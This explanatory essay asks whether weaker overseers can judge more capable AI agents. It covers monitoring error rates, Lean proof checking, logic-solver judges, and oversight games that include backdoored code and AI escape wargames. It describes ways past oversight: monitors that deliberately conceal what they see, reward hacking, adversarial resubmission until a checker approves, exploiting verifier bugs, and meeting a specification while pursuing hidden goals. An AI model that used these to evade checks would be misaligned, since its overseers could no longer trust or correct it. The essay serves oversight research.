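# Can a less capable overseer be the better judge of behaviour?

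## What would make a less capable overseer the better judge?

An overseer is a person, an AI model or an ordinary program that evaluates what another agent does. Examples include a senior doctor who signs off a junior's prescriptions and a bank's fraud software. In recent research the agent is usually a large language model, a program that generates text and, once connected to tools, can also run commands, send email and edit files. Institutions tend to have the more skilled party check the less skilled one. That arrangement is hard to keep with AI systems, because they already outperform most people at many tasks and keep improving. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills needed for a task.

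AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, and a human expert cannot easily tell whether one of its stranger moves is a blunder or part of a plan too deep for people to read. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans. The capability gap is the margin by which an agent is better than its overseer at the tasks in question, and they expect supervision to get harder as this gap widens. Whether anything can make up for the gap depends partly on what the overseer has to beat.

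### Weaker than whom?

An overseer can be less capable than the agent it judges, and it can also be less capable than another available overseer. Evidence about one comparison is weak evidence about the other. A small model might judge better than a large one even if neither can adequately judge an agent stronger than both, and an overseer that can adequately judge a stronger agent may still be the worst one available.

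An overseer weaker than the agent is worth using if its verdicts are more reliable than the agent's own word, and reliable enough to act on. The agent knows more about its own work than anyone checking it. If only knowledge counted, a chess engine would be the best judge of its own moves. But an agent may also have a stake in the verdict, or goals that its developers did not intend. Its report on itself is least reliable in those cases, which are also the ones where a check matters most.

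A company choosing an overseer might have its newest model, an older and smaller one, a specialist program and some human staff available. The most capable of these may not be the best judge, because a verdict needs good faith as well as skill. Bowman and colleagues separate the two in their experimental design. Their experts have both, their non-experts have good faith but lack some of the skill, and the model has most of the skill but can't be counted on to apply it as asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a core research gap that nobody has verified whether AI overseers are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Shah and colleagues want any safety argument to cover the worst case, in which the monitor is itself misaligned and deliberately doesn't report what it sees. Extra capability in such a monitor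 makes things worse.

Both comparisons apply to Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each risky command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests many click without reading. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, while the agent could run on a larger one. So the check may be weaker than the agent, and the user it replaces usually knows far more about the project.

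### What overseers do

Overseers of AI systems do three jobs: they score work for training, approve steps in advance and watch for misconduct.

In scoring, an overseer grades the answers a model produces during training, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. This takes more grades than people could provide, so developers ask people to compare a sample of answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an extension of this idea, recursive reward modelling, in which successively more capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems. Training pushes the system towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. The system may therefore end up reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the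 developers wanted the score to measure.

An overseer that approves steps in advance allows or blocks each proposed action before it happens. *ScopeJudge* (2026) deals with AI agents that probe computer networks for weaknesses and must stay within set limits. If the overseer allows a bad action, the violation happens, and if it blocks a good one, a human has to review the case. People who have to review too many such cases start approving them without looking. How much harm a wrong block does depends on what follows it. In Claude Code, the agent receives a reason for the refusal and looks for a safer route, and the program turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

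A monitor reads an agent's actions, or the reasoning the agent writes down as it works, and flags apparent misconduct. It sometimes has to consider the whole record, because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. It also has to be quick, since stolen data can't be taken back. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore gives a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. A weak monitor need not settle every case it reads. Shah and colleagues propose that cheap monitors read everything and send the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable and more expensive ones. Passing a case on is called escalation, and declining to judge it is called abstention.

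An overseer in any of these jobs can also get help from the systems it judges. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. If one system hides a subtle flaw in its answer, the other has reason to point it out and explain it, so the judge has to follow the objection but doesn't have to discover it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as a single model arguing for an answer and responding to the weaker judge's questions. The consultant has no opponent to contradict it. However, Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that debate puts whichever system defends the wrong answer under pressure to present the most compelling case for it.

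### Misses, false alarms and base rates

An overseer that sorts behaviour into good and bad can pass bad behaviour as good or flag good behaviour as bad. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measures these errors with a miss rate, the share of bad actions that the overseer passes, and a false alarm rate, the share of good actions that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because an overseer can get a miss rate of zero by flagging everything or a false alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing.

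Even together, the two don't show how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all behaviour that is bad. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of University of Texas at Austin lecture slides on spotting attacks on computer networks, gives an example in which 1% of connections are attacks and a detector correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless connections. Out of 1,000 connections, 10 are attacks, and the detector catches 9. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so 99 of its 108 alarms, or about 92%, are false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses the same arithmetic to argue that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in how well such detectors perform.

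The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in benchmarks built to study it. A monitor whose alarms are mostly correct in a test can therefore raise mostly false alarms in use, even if its false positive and false negative rates stay the same. In a widely used product, those false alarms can overwhelm the people who respond to them.

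### When the less accurate judge is better

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, so a miss and a false alarm lower it equally. Suppose two judges see the same 1,000 actions, 100 of which are bad.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions missed (of 100) | 40 | 15 |
| Good actions flagged (of 900) | 10 | 135 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 86% | 39% |

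A judge that passed every action without reading it would be 90% accurate on this set. It would be more accurate than B while catching no bad actions, so Judge A's much higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that A is the better judge.

B has 25 fewer misses than A but 125 more false alarms. That is five extra false alarms for each miss avoided, so B is the better judge whenever a miss does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm. B is clearly better if a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time and a miss can wipe a company's database. For a spam filter, a miss only puts one more advertisement in the inbox, while a false alarm can lose a real email, so A is better.

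The break-even point moves with the base rate. Write $m$ for a judge's miss rate, $f$ for its false alarm rate, $p$ for the base rate and $C$ for the cost of each kind of error. B is then better when

$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}} > \frac{f_B - f_A}{m_A - m_B}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right-hand side is 5 when 10% of actions are bad, 55 when 1% are bad, and 555 when 0.1% are bad. A suspicious judge that is worth using where misconduct is common can therefore do more harm than good where it is rare, unless a miss is catastrophic.

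There are two possible reasons why B catches more. B might be better at telling good actions from bad, or it might simply need less evidence before it objects. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that a single accuracy score for an AI overseer runs these together, and they borrow the remedy from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers pick a signal out of noise. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, the point at which the observer decides to speak up. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, draw the same line for AI agents deciding whether to act at all. In the standard version, sensitivity is

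$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of bad actions the judge flags, $F$ is the share of good actions it flags, and $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve.

This gives about 2.5 for Judge A and about 2.1 for Judge B. A is therefore the better discriminator, and B does better at high stakes only because it objects on weaker evidence. If someone reset A's criterion so that A also raised 135 false alarms, the same model predicts that A would miss about 7 bad actions, compared with B's 15. A weaker judge whose only advantage is suspicion therefore keeps its lead only while nobody can make the stronger judge equally suspicious. That can be difficult or impossible, since a user worn down by prompts can't easily become more suspicious, and a model that answers only yes or no provides no score whose cut-off could be moved. Chen and colleagues conclude that poor sensitivity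 calls for a more capable judge, whereas a badly placed criterion calls for recalibration.

If an overseer can estimate the probability that an action is bad, flagging it does less harm on average than letting it pass once that probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. When a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the overseer should flag anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being bad. When it does a hundred times as much, a 1% chance is enough. *Removable Defects* (2026), which takes its version of this rule from work that Chow published in 1957 and 1970, argues that the same detector should flag actions at lower probabilities as the stakes rise, and that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold.

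### What could make up for capability

A more capable overseer is not always a better judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives each AI model one rating for general ability and another for skill at a particular oversight task. In its theory, task skill stays flat while the model is too weak to do the task at all, then rises with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the task. If both overseers are on the upper plateau, the less capable one is just as skilled at the task, so other properties decide which judge to prefer. Where skill is still rising, those properties must outweigh the less capable overseer's lower skill. Four properties could plausibly make the less capable overseer the better judge.

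Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often it is right. A less capable judge can be better calibrated than a more capable one, because it may recognise how little it knows. For example, a judge that cannot tell which of two answers is correct and gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, while a judge that is right nine times in ten but always claims certainty is overconfident. The probability rule above fails without calibration, and so does any scheme in which a weak judge escalates the cases it is unsure about.

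Caution means withholding approval or reward when unsure, though a judge that refuses everything is useless. How cautious a judge is depends on its threshold for approval, which its designers can often set without teaching it anything new. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does this with conformal methods, statistical techniques that use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the rate of future errors within a stated bound.

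A less capable overseer can be the better judge if it has narrow expertise, meaning skill at judging one kind of behaviour. General capability is an average over many tasks, so an overseer can be well below another on average and still be better at the one task that matters. For example, a sniffer dog is less capable than its handler at nearly everything but better at finding explosives.

A judge is independent if it has no stake in the verdict and does not share the agent's blind spots. Independence depends on both the judge and the agent, so testing the judge alone cannot measure it. A stronger overseer may well be less independent than a weaker one, since models that learn from similar data in similar ways tend to have similar blind spots. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests running an AI overseer on a different model from the agent's, partly because models tend to favour their own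 outputs and partly because two copies of one model might collude. Designers can also protect a judge's independence by limiting what it reads. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the record that Claude Code's automated check receives, so that the agent cannot persuade the check to approve a dangerous command.

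## Is checking behaviour easier than producing it?

Calibration, caution, narrow expertise and independence would matter less if judging took less ability than acting. Many people in AI safety think it does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) writes that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano appeals to practical experience and offers little further argument.

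Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do alignment research and people to evaluate it, a plan that relies on evaluation being easier than doing the research. His *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives examples of things that are easier to evaluate than to do. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. A paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes 1,000 hours or more to produce and about 12 hours in total to review, yet separate review committees reach the same verdict on 77% of papers.

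The NeurIPS figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Real committees could also agree because they make the same mistakes. Shoppers can judge a phone because they get to use it. Leike notes that poor products often flood the market when buyers can't see quality, as with nutritional supplements whose contents only a laboratory can measure.

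Computer science has a more exact version of the argument. Suppose a university has to fit 100 exams into 10 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 10<sup>100</sup> possible timetables, far too many to try. But anyone can check a given timetable by going through the students one by one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has some evidence, such as a timetable that works, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no quick method solves every timetable problem of this kind, although checking a timetable is always quick.

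In October 2026 an OpenAI system disproved a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which set a minimum on how long the search must take. This does not make P equal to NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The gap in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one may be smaller than people thought, but nobody has shown that there is no gap.

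### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that this argument draws its examples from NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Such examples can only show that checking a solution is easier than finding one in cases where checking is easy.

Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. A programmer can write a program that halts (finishes instead of running for ever) in one line, but no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would loop for ever if the answer was "halts" and stop if it was "runs for ever", so the checker would be wrong about that program.

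The natural reply is that nobody needs a checker for arbitrary programs. A checker could approve only programs that have no loops and no functions that call themselves, since these always halt, and send everything else back for rewriting. It would have no misses but many false alarms, and an honest programmer with a simple job could usually comply. Similarly, harmful web code is hard to recognise, so many websites accept user posts only in a simple formatting language that can't express it.

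How well the reply works depends on who is submitting. Take a checker that does have some misses, with $m$, $f$ and $p$ again standing for the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate. If it returns whatever it rejects for another attempt, the share of approved work that is bad is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a strict checker approves only 10% of good work and 0.1% of bad work. If ordinary mistakes make a tenth of an agent's attempts bad, about one in 900 approved pieces will be bad. But an agent that wants to get something harmful approved will submit only harmful work, so everything the checker approves will be bad. Over 1,000 independent attempts, that agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a higher chance if it can learn from the rejections. Asking for new attempts until one is approved therefore protects well against mistakes but badly against an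 adversary, unless the checker never approves bad work.

Leike accepts that an adversary can make checking harder. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and an evaluator who has never heard of this trick will approve the training code. Leike also doubts that checking stays easier when the checker can't run the code for fear of what it might do. Rewriting a program from scratch might then take less work than finding the flaw in it.

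Optimists argue that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. They cite the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, because most of the tricks are obvious once explained. Wentworth replies that people would not notice flaws that nobody can explain to them, so having seen few such flaws is weak evidence that few exist. That is a fair point about flaws nobody could ever confirm, but researchers can still look for ones that take ten or a hundred hours. In software, they can also settle a dispute about whether a weakness is real by trying to exploit it.

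Even so, confirming that an action has no flaws can be harder than confirming a particular flaw. Confirming a flaw is like checking that a given timetable works, while ruling out flaws is like showing that no timetable works, for which there may be no short proof. An overseer who approves an action needs something close to assurance that it has no flaws, and gets it only if someone reliable has looked for flaws and would have reported them. The case for debate depends on a rival AI system doing this.

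Christiano and Wentworth could both be right, because they make different claims. Christiano claims that checking is easier than doing. Wentworth claims in *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano* that one property is enough to defeat a plan to hand alignment work to AI systems, if people's survival depends on that property and it is hard to check. Someone buying a chair, for example, can tell at once that it holds their weight but may take months to connect it with a sore neck. Wentworth's claim matters more for a weak overseer, because checking can be easier than doing and still be too hard for that overseer.

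### A judge that could never do the work

In mathematics, a program with almost no mathematical ability of its own can reliably check the work of the strongest provers. People and AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Lean counts a proof as valid only after its kernel, a small program described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), has checked it.

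The kernel receives a statement and a complete proof, so it does not have to search for one. Each step of the proof names the rule, definition or earlier theorem that justifies it, and the kernel checks that the justification fits. To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, the author writes the number as $2k$ and has to come up with $2k^2$ as half of its square. The kernel only applies the rules of algebra that the author cites and confirms that $2 \times 2k^2$ equals $(2k)^2$. It rejects the proof if any step fails, or if the author leaves a gap that a mathematician would readily fill in. Like the checker that bans loops, it has no misses but raises false alarms, and the author then has to try again.

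In October 2026, OpenAI's models produced a much harder proof for the kernel to check. They proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026, in Chinese) says the key was a newly constructed differential equation. The proof came on 18 October and the Lean version a day later. The kernel has no concept of a wave and could never have come up with the equation. It can still check the proof because each step is no harder to check than those in the example about even numbers, and a longer proof only takes more time.

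A kernel can have bugs too, and an AI system under pressure to produce a proof might exploit one. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs. Lean therefore now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's Claude models, supervised by Breitner, wrote one of them and a proof that it accepts no contradictions, provided that standard set theory has none. Another is the same kernel translated into a different programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both languages. Breitner has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

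### Proving the wrong statement

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a short example of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

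That slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) planted one in Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version used a subtraction that gives zero whenever the true result would be negative, instead of requiring an exact sum. As a result, 3 and 3 pass as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof.

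Mismatches also arise without any attempt to deceive. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its results, and Xena estimates that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, but it did not check the accompanying papers' further claim that there are infinitely many (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

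Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This can be easy. According to the Xena post, any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error in the Fermat example. But the Lean statement of the theorem classifying finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which any faithful translation requires, is in general even harder than the halting problem. They also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof, so Lean's approval of the Lean proof is no evidence that the written one is correct. Many particular cases are still easy, as they are for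 the halting problem, and a careful reader can still check a short statement. With Lean's kernel checking the proof, the reader has to judge only what the much shorter statement means, rather than whether a very long proof is correct.

### A small model with a logic solver

Most behaviour comes with no formal statement of what counts as good. In *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes one. The model breaks the user's request into separate requirements and identifies the facts each one depends on. Ordinary code then reads prices, dates and other structured data from the record of what the agent did, and the model answers small yes-or-no questions about the rest. The system writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language built for proving that programs meet their specifications, and Z3, a logic solver, checks whether they all hold. The solver uses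 only the agent's actions and their results, so the agent cannot sway it with arguments.

In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the solver rejects the trip because the dates don't match. A language model reading the whole record could easily overlook the one-day difference.

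The formal rule in the same example is slightly looser than the user's request. It requires the hotel booking to start on or after the day of arrival, whereas the user said *on* that day. A booking from 20 March would satisfy the rule but leave the traveller without a hotel for four nights.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on seven agents with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, and compared it with the same model judging the record directly. The ranges below run from each method's worst result to its best across the seven agents.

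| Test | What the judge looks for | Model alone | With logic solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 53–72% | 72–84% |
| VitaBench | Broken requirements in deliveries, bookings and travel | 59–74% | 64–82% |
| Deceivers | Made-up results | 61–71% | 90–97% |

To test whether a weak judge could oversee a strong agent, the researchers paired judges and agents from the Qwen-2.5 family, which range from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough guide to its capability). The judges saw 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. Without the solver, they were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agents and 62–71% about the largest. With the solver, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and even the 7B judge scored above 90% on the 72B agents. So a small model with a solver outperformed a model ten times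 its size without one. Much of the unaided judges' difficulty seems to be in combining facts correctly, which a solver can do for a judge of any size.

These accuracies measure agreement with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models. Errors that the judge shares with the panel therefore don't show up, and in the main comparison Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and a member of the panel. The agents in the deception test had also not been trained against this judge. Fabrication is a favourable case too, because when an agent invents a file, the record contains no real file. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes splits up the request wrongly or misreads the record.

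The paper also tests what happens when the judge shows agents the formal requirements they broke and asks them to revise their answers. After three rounds, the safety score of Claude Opus 4.5 as an agent rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, while that of the 7B Qwen model rose from 30.8% to 49.4%. These are large gains, but an agent that sees the requirements can also learn to satisfy their wording without meeting their intent. The paper acknowledges that an adversary could design agents that satisfy a specification while pursuing hidden goals.

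### Fuzzy tasks

A solver needs requirements that somebody can write down. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about work whose requirements nobody can write down. The paper calls a task crisp if it has a clear test of success, like a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement also errs systematically, and from here on "fuzzy task" means only these.

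Their example is the plan that Leike supported in 2022, in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research. The end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to covertly pursue its own goals. Developers cannot measure this by giving the model chances to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on smaller models, and then judge how much those reveal. Judging this is a fuzzy task. If people do it badly, agents that learn from their approval will too, and the reviewers will not notice.

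Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on human review of agents' work could lead to a disastrously wrong assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes the errors that people catch and leaves those they miss. Asking for another attempt then makes things worse, because each round favours work that fits the reviewers' mistaken judgements. Agents also make errors that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might save a test for covert scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Some arguments about very capable systems may also be too difficult for any human to review.

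The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose ten research papers each indicate that a new model is safe, any one of them would be enough if it were right, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Papers by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions that nobody has listed. FormalJudge's solver can combine its answers with a plain "and" because each is a yes or a no, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and nobody knows how those depend on one another.

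Science has often recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, since the experiment that exposes the mistake may be the release of a dangerous model. They see some hope in breaking fuzzy tasks into parts, as long as people judge the parts better than the whole, which is still an open question.

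Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they were the focus of its scalable oversight research for much of 2025. The team did not know why. Its best guess was that extra reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers, so methods that work by improving reasoning don't help either.

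Leike does not think this has to delay automated alignment research, because much of the field has measures of progress that agents can work towards, and people should still be able to follow what an agent of roughly human ability is doing. Where agents lack research taste, they could try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. This would help most where a bad idea fails visibly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even work that looks well defined involves many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to read the results. Repeating an experiment can expose a fluke, but it won't show that the experiment measured the wrong thing.

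## How far does general capability predict good judging?

Even when checking work is easier than doing it, a more capable checker may check it better than a less capable one. Lean's kernel is an exception, since general ability would not improve its proof checking. But most overseers are people or language models that have to work out for themselves whether something is right, and general ability usually helps them do that.

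Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Overall, better solvers were better judges. The link was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, with correlations above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect correlation). On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard reasoning problems, better solvers were no better at judging.

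In the same experiment, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong solvers tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. When the solver was strong, replacing a small judge with GPT-4o helped little because both judges missed more of the errors, so a small gap between two judges can mean that both are poor.

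A model's ability is also a better predictor of its overall judging accuracy than of whether any one verdict is right. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 11 models, those better at answering questions were usually better at judging answers too. But whether a model could answer a particular question was only weakly related to whether it judged another model's answer correctly. On average, the share of answers the judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. They therefore did well on correct answers even when they didn't know the answer themselves. When a judge had to answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference, the link between answering and judging correctly became much stronger.

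### Oversight as a contest

None of those solvers was trying to fool its judge. Engels and colleagues, whose flat, rising and flat curve appeared earlier, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that wants to get past it. Up to 14 models play both roles against one another, and each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, and the difference between them gives the overseer's chance of winning:

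$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{opponent}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

If the two ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer's chance is 1/11, or about 9%. At 200 points it is 24%, and at 800 points 1%.

The separate rating for general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In a simple counting game, the models' skill followed the curve that starts flat, rises with general ability and then flattens again. Two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models' skill levelled off once they found the perfect strategy, which is to land on 1, 6, 11 and 16.

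In the oversight games, a 400-point gap in general ability therefore need not mean a 400-point gap in the ratings that determine who wins. The gap in those ratings depends on how quickly each side's skill rises with general ability and on where each side starts.

| Game | What the overseer must do | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Overseers improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
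| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | Opponents improve fast, overseers barely | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, opponents barely | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, though debate still looks far better than the rest. Encouragingly, more capable debaters did not gain an advantage over the judge, probably because each faced an opponent arguing the other side.

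Opponents in the wargames also hardly improved with general ability, so the overseer's low success rate there, 9.4%, must have another cause. By the Elo formula, that rate puts the overseer at least 390 points behind its opponent in the ratings for this game. When a game favours the opponent that heavily from the start, it helps little that more capable opponents are no harder to stop.

Backdoor code is the most worrying game for anyone overseeing a stronger system. The opponent wins if it alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result on one chosen input, and the overseer doesn't flag it. Overseers barely improve at this game with general ability, so a less capable overseer has a smaller disadvantage here than in the other games. More capable opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect.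 This improvement must stop once nearly every backdoor works, yet the 10.0% estimate assumes that the trend continues. The game also counts only misses, not false alarms.

All four estimates go beyond the data. The models in the experiments span only 274 points of general ability, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points stronger. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and a model playing an escaping AI in a story may behave differently from one that is really trying to escape.

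### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table also allow for several overseers working in a chain, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the system developers want to use. Each overseer faces a smaller capability gap, but every check has to succeed.

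Suppose that skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight both rise by one point for each point of general ability. Write $G$ for the total gap in general ability, $A$ for the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent, and $n$ for the number of steps. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

$$P_n=\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(G/n-A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

If a game gives the overseer an advantage of 400 points, and the system is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer, a single check has a 1% chance of success. Chaining six steps of 200 points each raises this to 19%, the highest chance possible with any number of steps, so oversight still fails about four times in five.

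Chaining helps only if the game already favours the overseer. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, chaining lowers the chance of success. A single check across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two checks of 200 points raises the success rate of each to 24%, but both succeed only 6% of the time.

The formula treats the checks as independent, though the models in a chain may share blind spots. It also assumes that a model which passes its check will oversee the next one honestly. Nobody has tested that with these games, where each match is separate from the others.

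### Why a weak judge saves few labels

A judge that is often wrong could still be useful if its mistakes were predictable. Suppose developers want to know how often a new model answers correctly. Experts can check a sample of answers, but their time is expensive, while an AI judge can check millions cheaply. Developers could then use a small number of expert verdicts, or true labels, to estimate the judge's error. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this saves surprisingly little expert work when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

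A judge's scores certainly need some correction. If several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge would plus some others, the judge will mark a model wrong whenever the model is right and the judge would be wrong. It will therefore rank the models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Real models miss some questions the judge gets right, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges still tend to underrate models more accurate than themselves and overrate less accurate ones.

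The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and so is each verdict.
- The experts label a random sample of answers.
- The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy must be right on average.
- The judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly.

Under these conditions, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed for a given precision by more than half. This limit holds however many verdicts the judge gives.

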